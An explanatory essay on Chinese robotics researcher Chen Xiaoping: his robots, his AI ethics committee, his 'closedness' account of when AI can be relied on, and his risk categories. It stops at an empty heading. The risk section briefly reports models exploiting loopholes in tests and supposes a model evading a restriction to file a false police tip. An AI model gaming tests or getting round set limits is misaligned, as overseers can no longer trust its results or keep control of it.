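# Chen Xiaoping on AI Ethics, Risk and Governance

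## Who is Chen Xiaoping, and what was his ethics committee set up to do?

Chen Xiaoping (陈小平) is a Chinese robotics researcher at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, Anhui province. He led the teams that developed the service robot KeJia and the humanlike robot Jia Jia. In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the national learned society for the field, appointed him to set up its committee on AI ethics. He has also written about AI ethics under his own name, mostly between 2019 and 2021, covering the conditions under which current AI methods work, the risks that matter most, and ways to steer innovation towards social benefit.

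Chen came to ethics as an engineer. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, made him a fellow of its China centre for 2021–2022. Its profile, *Xiaoping Chen*, lists him as director of USTC's Robotics Laboratory and chair of the Chinese committee of RoboCup, an annual international robot competition. He was general chair of RoboCup in 2008 and 2015. His projects had by then won twelve RoboCup world titles, along with prizes for best autonomous robot and best general-purpose robot at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main research meetings.

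### KeJia and Jia Jia

USTC started the KeJia project at the end of 2008 and took the robot to RoboCup the following year, China Daily (2014) reported. The project aimed to build a robot that could take requests from people at home. "If you wave to the robot, it will come to you," Chen told the paper, and if you asked for a drink, it would pick the right one from several and bring it over. By 2014 the team had a professor, four assistant professors and about 30 students, and was thinking about how to find a market.

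That July KeJia won RoboCup@Home, the league for household robots, in João Pessoa, Brazil. Its benchmark tests take place in a realistic, non-standardised home. KeJia scored 8,555 points, 3,600 more than the runner-up, according to China Daily's *Human-robot technology takes quantum leap* (2014).

Fetching a drink on request is hard for a robot because people leave out most of the information it needs. Someone who says "I am thirsty" has mentioned neither an object nor an action. *Understanding User Instructions by Utilizing Open Knowledge for Service Robots* (Lu, Wu and Chen, 2016) describes how KeJia supplied the missing information. The software turns speech into text and looks up the request in OMICS, a database of household common sense that internet users contributed. One table matches wishes to tasks, so that feeling thirsty leads to offering a drink. Another breaks a task into steps: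 get a glass, get a bottle, fill the glass, hand it over.

For each step, the program identifies which sense of the verb applies and fills in missing details, such as where the object is now and where it should end up. If the step matches something the robot can already do, the program adds that action to the plan. Otherwise, a logic-based planner searches for a sequence of the robot's own movements that fits a formal definition of the verb, which states what must be true before and after the action. If that fails, the program searches the database for another task with the same meaning. If it can't plan any of these either, it stops.

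Lu and colleagues tested the method on 11,885 tasks and 467 wishes from OMICS and reported a substantial improvement in understanding. They also used it in competition, where KeJia followed referees' instructions in English and took one first and two second places in three years. This is good evidence that the approach worked outside a simulation, but weaker evidence that it would work in ordinary homes. Lu and colleagues assume that the robot already has every low-level skill a plan calls for, though they acknowledge that in practice a robot must learn most of them one by one.

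Gripping is one such skill, and the laboratory worked on it separately. KeJia's two-fingered hand won the "Best in Manipulation" award at RoboCup 2017 in Nagoya, Japan, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic hand picks up a top prize at RoboCup 2017* (2017). USTC said the design reduced the robot's need to analyze an object's shape accurately before grasping it. The state news agency Xinhua also covered a project that connected KeJia through cloud computing with CoBot, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, to test whether very different machines could share knowledge and work together.

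Chen also drew attention for Jia Jia, a robot that USTC unveiled on 15 April 2016 after three years of work. It looked like a young woman, spoke, moved its lips in time with its speech and made small facial expressions, according to Xinhua's *New interactive 'robot goddess' unveiled in east China* (2016). It could not laugh or cry. Chen said he hoped it would become a wise "robot goddess", and the nickname stuck. He wanted it to recognise people's facial expressions, and had no plans yet to mass-produce it. The Jakarta Post (2016) reported that he believed Jia Jia would make a good assistant for the elderly.

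The robot's conversation was much less advanced than its face. When Chen showed it at an economic conference in Shanghai in January 2017, it answered a question about the day's weather, recognised the gender of the people talking to it and managed some basic small talk. AFP's *Chinese humanoid robot turns on the charm in Shanghai* (2017) reported that simple questions often stumped it. Chen nevertheless predicted that robots would have many applications in China within five to ten years, in restaurants, hospitals, nursing homes and households. He argued that growing prosperity was putting young people off jobs such as waitressing and that an ageing population would need more carers.

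In 2017, Chen told AFP that he did not expect a big impact on society as long as development went step by step and under control. "It won't harm human beings," he said. Within two years he was setting up a committee to study what harm such machines might do. This doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind, because his earlier remark already made safety depend on control, and someone has to work out what control requires.

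### A committee inside a learned society

CAAI is an association of researchers. In 2019, Xinhua described it as China's only state-level AI association and said its members included 22 academicians from the national academies of science and engineering. "State-level" refers to its national standing. As a learned society, CAAI can hold conferences, convene experts and recommend rules, but it cannot pass a law, license a product or fine a company. Those powers belong to ministries and regulators. The government also issues measures such as the national ones on AI ethics, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated in draft. Anything Chen's committee wrote would therefore be advice until someone with authority adopted it.

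The committee held its first conference in 2018, after the appointment that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines*, an interview from January 2019. Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* made the committee's plan public on 10 January 2019. The committee would first study data services, medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and robots that care for old people, then release the research to the public and submit draft guidelines to policy-makers. Chen set no deadline, saying the subject was complicated and the work would take quite a while.

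Chen hoped to bring AI researchers, industry leaders and social scientists onto the committee. The South China Morning Post added that experts in sociology and law took part in the discussions. Neither report names a member other than Chen, so it is hard to judge how closely the committee matched that mix or how much influence the non-engineers had.

The committee's work started in 2018, when by Chen's own account there was not yet much emphasis on AI ethics in China. He told the South China Morning Post that there would be no need to discuss the ethics of a technology still far from use, but that research becomes worthwhile when people might apply the technology on a large scale within the next 10 or 20 years. He thought AI in China had reached that point, and that care of the elderly was particularly urgent. As a second reason, he told Xinhua that many AI applications, unlike other technologies,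 could act autonomously. He said a humanoid robot might one day become part of people's daily lives, and nobody could say for certain what risks would come with it.

A few weeks earlier, the Shenzhen-based scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited twins, and interest in biomedical ethics had surged. Chen hoped AI would get similar attention in universities and industry. But he told South China Morning Post that the risks of AI lay "mostly in the applications, not in the technology itself", which meant that people could avoid certain directions or take steps to contain the risk. If the risks arise mostly in use, it makes sense for the committee to study hospitals and cars one at a time before writing general rules, as it planned.

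In May 2019 CAAI took the project to the Global AI Technology Conference in Nanjing. Li Deyi, the association's head, said he had great expectations of the committee and wanted contributions from abroad. Several foreign scholars were receptive. Wendell Wallach, an AI ethicist at Yale, wanted Chinese researchers to attend an international congress on AI governance that he expected in April 2020. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology, said he and Wallach agreed that China, Europe and the United States needed to cooperate more. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo suggested comparative research within East Asia, since attitudes to humanoid robots differ between East and West.

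These remarks appear in *China addresses building ethical AI*, an interview with Chen that Xinhua published on 12 June 2019. By then his ambitions had grown from guidelines to a whole system of AI ethics, with mechanisms to carry the guidelines out. He said that guidelines alone would not be enough, and that the industry's capacity to put them in place lagged far behind its technology. The system would run from a lasting mission through ethical rules to compulsory codes of practice, which a learned society has no power to impose. He also raised questions that a list of prohibitions could hardly settle, such as how to weigh the gains from automation against the harm to people who lose their jobs.

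Chen told Xinhua that research leaders at several organisations, including Microsoft, the news app Jinri Toutiao, the China Robot Industry Alliance and the Berggruen centre at Peking University, had expressed support for the plan. A version that China Daily carried a week later, Xinhua's *China hosts conference to promote AI ethical standards* (2019), names only the alliance and the Berggruen centre. Neither version says that any of the four had joined the work or promised to follow its results.

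### What became of the guidelines

It is unclear when the committee was founded. Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of AI ethics research in China, writes that CAAI founded it on 26 May 2019, a date taken from a Berggruen Institute report on an AI ethics forum. But Xinhua reported in January 2019 that the committee already existed, and an article of 11 December 2019 in Hou's reference list still describes Chen as director of a committee "(筹)", meaning "in preparation".

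The committee probably began work before it formally existed. On this reading, Chen began assembling it in 2018, CAAI launched it publicly in May 2019, the month of the Nanjing conference, and the formalities were still incomplete in December. Alternatively, the December article may have used an old title. Either way, Chen's appointment and the first meeting both date from 2018, and 26 May 2019 is best taken as the date of a launch. It remains unclear when CAAI gave the committee full status.

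The guidelines are a larger gap in the record. Hou, whose survey runs to January 2021, could not confirm any concrete output from the committee, though he expected it to become an important centre for AI ethics in China. He did not claim that his survey was complete. No published text of the guidelines has been found since, but that does not mean none exists. The plan in January 2019 was to publish the research and submit the draft to policy-makers, and a draft sent only to officials might leave little public trace.

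The committee and the Berggruen centre at Peking University co-hosted a forum on AI ethics "from a global perspective", in Hangzhou and online, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*. The forum was about how to apply widely accepted principles such as privacy, safety and transparency in practice. Meanwhile, the state has begun working on issues that Chen had identified. On 30 November 2026 a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, a body separate from CAAI, issued ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots, as Liu Yin (刘垠, 2026) reported in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*.

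The committee's current name and director are unconfirmed. Xinhua called it the Professional Committee for AI Ethics in 2019, Hou uses two slightly different Japanese names, and the Hangzhou forum announcement uses "AI Ethics Committee". Sources from 2019 to 2022 list Chen as its director.

USTC's AI ethics website recommends the textbook 《人工智能伦理导引》 ("An Introduction to AI Ethics") to students on its expert recommendations page (专家推荐). Chen or the committee may have contributed to the book, but the entry names no author or editor, so this is unconfirmed. The same page lists three pieces published under Chen's own name: a 2020 article in the journal 《哲学研究》 on the goals and tasks of AI ethics, a 2021 article in 《科学与社会》 on AI's technical conditions and risks, and a 2021 interview about innovation. The listing does not present them as the committee's position.

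## When does he think current AI can be relied on?

For Chen, whether people can rely on AI depends largely on where they use it. In *Artificial Intelligence: Applicability, risk analysis, and innovation mode upgrading*, an article in 《科学与社会》, Chen (2021) argued that existing methods suit an application only if the setting is closed. Closedness (封闭性) means that people can fix everything that matters to the task in advance, either in a model or in data and criteria for success. A board game is closed, but a family kitchen is open because nobody can list beforehand everything that might turn up in it.

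Chen first set out the idea in a 2020 article and returned to it in a December 2024 paper on large language models, *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新* ("Logical Enhancement of Large Language Models and Industrial Innovation Driven by Artificial Intelligence Technologies"). The later paper's author note lists him as director of CAAI's working committee on AI ethics and governance, so he still led the association's ethics work in late 2024. Its reference list includes the textbook 《人工智能伦理导引》 under his name.

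Chen considers a program logically reliable at a task only if it always performs the task correctly. Such reliability hardly matters in casual chat, because users mainly want a reply. But many industries want answers that are right at least 99.9% of the time, and would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

### Two families of methods

Chen divides AI into two families. The first is 强力法, or "brute-force" methods, in which a program reasons or searches over an explicit model. People write a fairly small number of general rules, and the program applies them. This family includes formal reasoning and automated planning, and the planner that KeJia used to turn a verb into a series of movements seems to fit this description too. Chen considers these methods explainable and logically reliable.

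However, Chen says in the 2024 paper that brute-force methods can't deal effectively with statements that aren't "logically well-formed" in the way that formulas in logic and mathematics are. His example is a puzzle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a language model in June 2024. A farmer wants to cross a river with two chickens, in a boat that holds one person and two animals. How many crossings does he need? The answer is one, but the model said five. Chen points out that the puzzle never states that a farmer is a person or that chickens are animals. People supply these facts without noticing, but a logic program couldn't apply the boat's limits to the passengers unless its input included them.

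The second family is 训练法, or training methods, in which a neural network adjusts its parameters to fit data. Large language models belong to it. The condition here concerns the data, since Chen holds that nobody can collect enough of it for an open setting. He regards trained networks as neither explainable nor logically reliable at present. Closedness therefore seems to help the two families differently. It gives a reasoning program a complete description to work from, which can support a guarantee, while it gives a trained network adequate examples, which can make it very good at a task without guaranteeing any particular answer.

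The title of the 2020 article also includes the term "strong closedness" (强封闭性). Neither the English abstract of the 2021 article nor the 2024 paper defines it, so it is unconfirmed whether Chen meant a further condition about the harm a mistake could do. Such a condition would make sense, because two settings could be equally closed and still differ greatly in how much harm one failure does. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that issued the robot guidelines of November 2026, told Liu Yin that people may be able to roll back a software error, whereas a robot's misjudgement can become an irreversible physical act.

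### How AlphaGo Zero closed the game of Go

Chen's main example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that David Silver and colleagues described in the 2017 paper "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge". It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player.

But before the first game, people had supplied the rules, including what counts as a win, and the list of 362 possible moves (a stone on any of the board's 361 points, or a pass). They had also designed the program's learning method. The program learned through training to judge which positions were promising and which moves deserved attention.

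In the 2024 paper Chen adds a more technical point. In classical planning theory, the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of a situation *s′* that might follow, and γ sets how much the future counts. T is the probability that the action leads to *s′*. In Go, that probability depends on how the opponent replies, which the program cannot fully know. Chen locates the game's openness here. AlphaGo Zero used a different definition:

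Q(s, a) = (1 / N(s, a)) Σ V(s′)

N(s, a) is the number of times the program's search has tried the move, and the sum runs over the positions that those tries reached. The value of a move is now the average estimated chance of winning, and T no longer appears. Chen says the new definition "closed" the game because the average doesn't refer to a particular opponent. He calls AlphaGo Zero the first successful case of closing an open problem (封闭化).

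Strictly speaking, the opponent is still there. The program learned its estimates by playing itself, so it replaced an unknown opponent with a familiar one. A player who steered the game into positions that were rare in training might still find a weakness. Chen's example shows that people can make a problem manageable by redefining it, though some uncertainty may remain.

This is why Chen concluded in 2021 that the remarkable abilities of existing AI do not come completely from autonomous learning. His conclusion is compatible with the title of Silver and colleagues' paper, because the title refers to knowledge of how to play well, while Chen is concerned with who prepared the problem. Anyone hoping to repeat the success in a hospital or a factory would first need someone who could do the same preparation there, and a hospital has no equivalent of a game's rules for deciding when play ends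 and who has won.

### His view of large language models

Chen has written about large language models since 2023, and the 2024 paper gives the fullest account of his view, starting with how the models generate text. A model breaks text into tokens, roughly words, characters and punctuation marks, and learns how strongly they are associated. It then predicts one token after another. Chen imagines a model trained on only two sentences, "I want to go online, please open the browser" and "I want to listen to music, please open the speaker". Given "I want to listen to music, please open", the model will always choose "speaker", because nothing else follows that phrase in its training material.

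He turned this into a formal theory with three axioms. First, degrees of association lie between 0 and 1. Second, if every token in a context is associated with one continuation at least as strongly as with another, so is the context as a whole. Third, the model picks the continuation with the strongest association. Chen says the theory explains most of the odd behaviour that researchers had found in models, and could predict it. He excludes fine-tuning, the later training on human feedback, which he still considers a black box.

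He bases most of his argument on three tests. In August 2023 the researcher Konstantine Arkoudas showed a model a statement with 27 negation signs in front of it and asked how many there were. It answered 28. A model that miscounts negations can mistake a claim for its opposite. In a test by Qin and colleagues from February 2023, ChatGPT had to work out how many six-yuan toys a child could buy with 21 yuan plus another 15. It answered five, then explained correctly that 36 divided by 6 is six, but left its first answer unchanged. Arkoudas also asked GPT-4 for subsets of a list of numbers that add up to 37. No such subsets exist, because every number on the list was even, but GPT-4 gave answers anyway.

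Chen matches each failure to a rule from the logic of knowledge. What a system knows should be true. If it knows something, it should know that it knows it, and so use it when asked. If it doesn't know something, it should know that it doesn't, and decline to answer. He concluded that large models met none of these three rules.

These tests are now out of date, and some of Chen's explanation was weak even in 2024. His axioms, as that paper states them, rule out very little. A program that counted perfectly and gave the right next token the highest score would satisfy all three, so although the axioms can describe a model that miscounts, they can't show that a model must miscount.

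Chen also disagreed with researchers who expected more parameters and more training to cure the models' faults. He argued that natural language is open, so no amount of text can be sufficient. In his view, what models do differs in kind from logical reasoning, and more data could not turn one into the other. Zhang Liying (张立英), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes a milder position in *大语言模型推理机制探索* ("Exploring the Inference Mechanism of Large Language Models"). She too describes the models' reasoning as essentially pattern matching, but she counts it as a kind of reasoning that works from the bottom up, while people apply rules from the top down. She thinks the two can be combined, for instance by adding outside standards for judging a model's reasoning.

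### Closing off part of a factory

Chen also wanted to combine them, but with a strict division of labour. His 2024 proposal for manufacturing begins by changing the workplace. Engineers choose a fairly self-contained part of an industry and create a standard language that describes it without any uncertainty. This may mean altering the equipment, the production process or how people organise the work. They then rebuild the field's knowledge in that language, so that a program can decide whether any given goal follows from any given set of conditions.

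A language model trained for the industry translates a user's request into the standard language but does no reasoning. An engineer who knows both the trade and the system checks that the translation matches what the user meant. A brute-force reasoning program then works out the answer. Before anyone uses the system, its developers verify the program's logic with automated proof tools and test its conclusions against representative data from the field.

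Chen claims that such a system would meet all three rules of knowledge, with one gap. The model may mistranslate ordinary language into formal language, and the engineer may miss the error. Most of the scheme's difficulty also lies in its first two steps. A complete description may be feasible for one production line, but it is much harder to imagine for a whole hospital ward. Chen reports no working system built this way.

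### A cup in the kitchen

An elderly woman might ask a robot at home to bring her a cup. This everyday task, which is not one of Chen's examples, shows what the conditions require.

With brute-force methods, the robot needs a model that includes the cup, the cupboard, the route and the effect of each movement. The plan will be correct as long as the model is. If a grandson has left the cup beside the bath, or a toy in the hall, the robot will still reason correctly, but from a model that no longer matches the home. With training methods, the robot needs examples of enough cups, grips and lighting conditions, and its developers need a criterion for success. "The cup arrives" is too loose, because the robot could meet it after spilling half the tea.

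The family could partly close the task by buying identical cups, keeping them on a marked shelf and leaving the hall clear. The robot would then fail less often, even though it would be no more intelligent. Whether they should trust it also depends on what is in the cup, since dropping an empty plastic cup does no harm, but spilling hot tea on someone may put her in hospital.

### The evidence from 2026

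Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot company Unitree, described much the same pattern in a speech on 20 August, which Gao Yali (高雅丽, 2026) reported in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*. Wang said that with enough data from a fixed setting, a robot's success rate can approach 100%, but it falls sharply if the objects or surroundings change a little. Unitree's robots could do simple assembly, but more slowly than people, and they had to be retrained for each new task. Wang gave no trial results, but he sells robots and had listed his company on the stock market the day before, so he had little reason to exaggerate the robots' weaknesses.

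Others in the field agree. Liu Yuchao, secretary-general of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, said in November that automation works on repeatable production lines but struggles with folding clothes and wiping tables, where the right force depends on an object's material, hardness and weight. The same article, Wang Qian's (王倩, 2026) *机器人还要多久才能学会擦桌子？*, quotes another computer scientist, Chen Xilin, as saying that the robots that danced convincingly at the Spring Festival Gala had to be carried on and off the stage.

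The boundary is moving, though. In an interview with Jiang Qingling (江庆龄, 2026), *孙立宁：辩证看待具身智能现状，给技术成长多一点耐心*, the roboticist Sun Lining said that older industrial robots might stop working when an object's shape changed. Newer ones can judge how tight a bottle cap is and how hard to twist it, if the bottles are broadly similar. They are still a long way from deciding for themselves where to hold any bottle and how to open it. Sun expects robots that bring medicine or coffee in about three years, if they can follow a person's fixed daily habits. A fixed routine closes part of the home, as the marked shelf would.

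Wang's explanation for the failures differs from Chen's. He said a language model takes in and puts out digital code with almost no loss, while a robot adds a small error each time it senses and moves, and often misses an object in the last few millimetres or centimetres. Chen classes both language and unprepared physical settings as open, which should make both hard for AI. But AI has advanced much faster with language, so openness alone can't explain the difference.

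Mathematics is the harder test. An AI system from Peking University solved an algebra problem that Dan Anderson of the University of Iowa posed in 2014, according to Peking University's *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026). With essentially no human help, the system worked through decades of mathematical literature, found a proof and rewrote it in a language a computer can check. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians checked that proof, The Decoder reported.

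One part of Chen's account still holds after these results. Formal proof is as closed as a task can be, because the rules of inference are fixed and a checker accepts or rejects each step. The model may make many wrong attempts, but the checker will reject them. The guarantee comes from a brute-force method, as Chen said it must. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, which is the gap Chen identified.

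The limit he placed on the models themselves does not hold up. In his factory scheme the language model only translates, because he thought it could not be trusted to reason and that more training would not help. In the 2026 proofs, AI did the reasoning and the checking came afterwards. Closedness therefore looks like a sound condition for guaranteeing an answer, but much too strict for finding one. Defending the broader claim by calling mathematics closed would leave little of it, because Chen argued in 2024 that trained models lacked basic mathematical and logical abilities.

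Software falls between proofs and kitchens in how far AI can be relied on. General-purpose models now carry out long programming jobs, and automatic tests catch many of their errors, but a test covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Liu Yuchao also recommends defining exactly what a system may do, recording its actions, trying it in isolation first and keeping a way to restore the last good state. He warns that people now build software agents with free tools and put them online without any of these precautions.

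## Which AI risks does he take most seriously?

In a December 2019 article for the magazine 《金融电子化》, summarised by Hou, Chen sorted his worries about AI into three kinds. Technical loss of control is the risk that AI escapes human control or comes to rule people. Technical misuse is harm to users, such as privacy violations and unfairness, from immature or ethically unregulated technology. Loss of control in application is the risk that widespread use has serious social effects, such as eliminating jobs faster than workers can find new ones.

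Chen's answers come close to ranking the risks, though Hou reports no explicit ranking. Chen wrote that misuse was already occurring, regarded the changes to work as unavoidable, and treated rule by AI as a long-term question.

### Harm that had already begun

Chen blamed misuse on the lack of suitable rules and on scientists, companies and regulators not yet understanding the ethical problems well enough. But he did not want the industry to slow down. He argued that new industries have always had problems at the start and that only further development of the technology and the industry can solve them, so holding the industry back would just delay the solution.

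This is plausible for some faults. A speech recogniser that struggles with regional accents will probably improve as its makers collect more recordings. Privacy is different, because a company that earns money from personal data has little reason to collect less of it as it grows. Du Yanyong, another Chinese scholar in Hou's survey, had argued for the opposite policy in 2016. Du thought AI would bring unpredictable risks even if it never surpassed people, and proposed limiting both where people use it and how intelligent it may become.

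Chen gave a fuller explanation in a 2021 article in 《科学与社会》. In the abstract, he attributes widely discussed problems such as user privacy to three causes: codes of practice arrive late, traditional design methods suffer from "ethical non-closedness", and people don't predict long-term effects well enough.

"Ethical non-closedness" probably means that designers settle the technical requirements in advance but leave the ethical ones open. The article's reference list includes a 2011 paper by Noëmi Manders-Huits on the difficulty of building moral values into design, which supports this reading. For example, a hospital might order a robot with a camera and specify how quickly it must find a patient, but not who may watch the recordings. The engineers could meet every requirement and still create a privacy problem.

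These causes weaken his earlier case against slowing down. A regulator can write a code of practice, and a company can change its specifications, without waiting for better technology. If long-term effects are hard to predict, a slower rollout would also give people time to notice them. Some effects appear only once many people use a product, as Chen could point out, but this favours introducing it gradually rather than quickly. The abstract also names Schumpeterian innovation, the commercial model in which entrepreneurs bring new combinations to market for profit, as a deeper cause of many ethical risks. If that model is part of the trouble, more growth under it is unlikely to be enough.

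### Jobs lost and jobs nobody wants

On employment, Chen said in 2019 that much company work was simple, mechanical and contrary to human nature, and that employers were already struggling to fill such jobs. He attributed both the shortages and unemployment to rising productivity and the movement of industries, and concluded that companies could no longer avoid using AI.

Labour shortages show that machines can take over some jobs without putting anyone out of work. But the risk Chen defined was about speed, and a vacancy on a packing line is little help to a translator who has just lost her job. Even if companies can't avoid AI, they and the government can influence how fast it spreads and who pays for retraining.

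Hou also reports that the philosopher Zhao Tingyang had raised a different worry in 2018. He imagined AI producing so much wealth that society no longer needed most human labour. People who wanted to work would then have nothing to do, and their lives would lose meaning. Income support would not solve that. Chen's argument works best if AI mainly takes jobs that people are glad to lose, which was easier to assume in 2019. AI now also writes software and proves theorems, which many people enjoy doing.

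### Could AI come to rule people?

Chen doubted that it would, writing that the prediction had not come from AI specialists and that no firm evidence showed such a future must arrive. He therefore considered it impossible in the short term. He thought people had to face the risk in the long term, and that objective scientific research would serve them better than speculation.

His first reason did not hold for long, even within China. In 2021 Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎), Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues published *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"). Huang and Gao are well-known computer scientists. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work, which, judging by its project number, probably began in 2019, the year of Chen's article.

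The paper warns that humanity may face major security risks once strong AI, or artificial general intelligence, arrives. It traces them to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to an autonomous consciousness that people could not control. It proposes assessing a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. During research, the paper says, developers should verify the underlying theory, make models interpretable and strictly limit the system's basic values. Once the system is in use, it says, people should guard against security problems that humans cause, select the system's motives and give it human values.

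Chen would accept much of this. He too thinks that trained networks are neither explainable nor logically reliable. He probably disagrees mainly about autonomy, since he argued in 2021 that AI's remarkable abilities did not come entirely from its own learning. He may disagree less about timing, because Liu and colleagues also place the danger in a future era. Their paper is the kind of technical study that Chen had asked for.

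His second reason is weaker. A lack of proof that something must happen does not make it impossible, even in the short term, and people insure their houses without evidence that they will burn down. Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put the burden of proof on the claim that superintelligence can be kept safe. In April 2026 he said there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep it safe enough to avoid catastrophe. He had earlier told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence.

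Two philosophers in Hou's survey explain why waiting for evidence could be dangerous. Zhao considered an AI that could invent language and reflect on its own system as a whole. He thought such an AI would be like a god, and that humans would lose their place in the world. He proposed building in a self-destruct program, but an AI that can examine its whole system might find the program and disable it.

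In 2020, Wang Tian'en drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work to argue that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity as a whole. He saw theoretical and practical difficulties both in building moral rules into AI and in giving it human values. People find it hard to say what values one person should hold, and choosing them for a machine is harder. Wang hoped that a future super-AI could help, but people would have to trust it before solving the problem of its values.

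His other, stronger suggestion was that because people are now creating a world of artificial beings, they should think like creators and take responsibility for all the consequences. If one of those consequences could be permanent, firm evidence might come too late to be useful.

### What happened by 2026

As of December 2026, no AI system rules people, so Chen's short-term judgement has held for seven years. But technical loss of control also includes AI escaping human control, and the evidence on that is less reassuring.

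Developers have repeatedly found that models exploit loopholes in tests instead of doing the task as intended. A model with internet access could work around a restriction during a test and submit a false tip to a police website.

Such an incident would fall far short of AI ruling people, which would require a system to gain power that people could not take back. A false tip is not an attempt to gain power, and it requires no consciousness or hidden ambition. The incident would still be worrying because the model would have got around limits that people had set. The same behavior would matter much more in a system with greater abilities and access, and people could not stop it if they did not notice it.

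Such cases do not fit clearly into any of Chen's categories. They are too minor to resemble AI rule, and "misuse" fits badly because the police in this example are not using the model. Small failures of control deserve their own category, partly because researchers can study them now, which would meet Chen's demand for scientific research in place of speculation.

Chinese officials have meanwhile begun to discuss loss of control openly. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, went further. It warned that the most advanced models already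 showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

These warnings show that the subject has become politically respectable in China, but not how likely a catastrophe is. MIRI chose the memo's quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they can't show how widely Chinese officials or scientists share the concern. Still, China's president now wants emergency systems for a risk that Chen treated in 2019 as a matter for long-term research.

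### Neither a person nor a thing

Chen has also described the risk that people may become attached to robots that only appear to have feelings. This risk does not depend on AI gaining any power.

Chen had himself tried to make robots emotionally appealing. Global Times' *Professor instills "Chinese virtues" in service robot* (2019), a profile whose text dates from the unveiling of his robot Jia Jia in April 2016, reported that he wanted robots to relate to people better than cold machines do. He therefore made Jia Jia able to identify and respond to a user's expression. The robot also smiled when it said it was happy. Chen told The Jakarta Post that he hoped its pleasant looks and friendly conversation would help ease people's fear of robots.

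In a July 2020 article in China Science Daily (中国科学报), Chen said that experiments with the robot Jia Jia had produced a new kind of human experience. According to Hou's summary, participants clearly felt that the robot was neither a person nor a thing. Chen suggested that a third kind of being might be emerging, which he called "非人，非物" ("non-human, non-thing").

It is unclear how he established this. Hou does not say how many people took part, how long they spent with Jia Jia, what the researchers asked them, or whether anyone compared their reactions with those to a plainer robot. The wording of the question could matter a great deal, because someone who has to choose between "person" and "thing" may reject both but might call Jia Jia "a very lifelike machine" if that were an option. The finding is best treated as an interesting observation by the robot's maker, and it can't show how common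 the reaction is.

Chen took the idea further in his September 2020 article in 《哲学研究》. He expected part of the public to accept emotionally interactive robots in the near future. He wrote that people usually don't care whether a robot's emotions are real, though scientists and philosophers assume they do, and that people don't carefully distinguish a robot's feelings from a human's. He said experts could hardly support this attitude, and asked whether society should accept the people who hold it or correct them.

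The answer depends on what these people believe. Someone who thinks that a robot truly misses her when she goes out is mistaken about a fact, and an explanation might correct her. Someone else may know that the robot feels nothing and still enjoy its company. She holds no false belief, so changing her mind would mean changing what she values, which needs a stronger justification, such as evidence that the robot is harming her. Jia Jia's participants seem closer to the second case, since they knew they were not dealing with a human.

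Other Chinese scholars supply arguments for each answer. Fu Changzhen argued in 2019 that a robot's emotions were probably just reactions to situations, while people also have natural feelings. On that view, a user who ignores the difference overlooks something important. Dai Yibin argued in 2020 that robots cannot be moral agents because they have no mental states, but that people might still owe some of them moral consideration. These could include a robot that has learned language and actively engages with people, as a care robot might, or one with which someone has a meaningful relationship. Dai's view makes acceptance more reasonable, though a meaningful relationship can still be bad for the person.

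### The robot guidelines of November 2026

The national robot research guidelines of 30 November 2026 address much the same problem. People's Daily reported that research institutions and researchers are to use them as a reference. The guidelines make developers responsible for addressing the problem, which leaves open whether users' attitudes need correcting.

Under the guidelines, an intelligent robot should carry an easily recognisable identity mark. According to Xinhua, developers must not hide that it is not human or deliberately imitate a human identity in a way that misleads people. Liu Yin quoted the researcher Gao Xuesong, who explained that people can decide for themselves how to deal with a robot only if they know it is one. The rule would not necessarily forbid a face like Jia Jia's, as long as nobody mistook the robot for a real woman.

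But a label saying that a robot is a machine doesn't help the people Chen described, who already know this. An elderly widower, for example, may tell a companion robot about his day every evening and gradually stop phoning his daughter. Other parts of the guidelines fit his case better. Developers of robots that offer emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty in leaving. They should also provide a way to end the relationship, and must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment. Robots for children, older people and disabled people need a separate risk assessment and protection against emotional manipulation.

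Neither Xinhua nor Liu Yin mentions Chen, and the overlap in subject is no evidence that he influenced the text.

The hardest cases will be robots that create attachment nobody intended. A robot that remembers the widower's stories and answers kindly may make him dependent even if its developers never measured how long he talked to it. The developers would then have to judge how much attachment is too much, and neither news report mentions a threshold. Ending the relationship could also hurt him. An off button is easy to build, but he may need help from his daughter or a carer before he can bring himself to press it.

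## How does he think AI should be governed?

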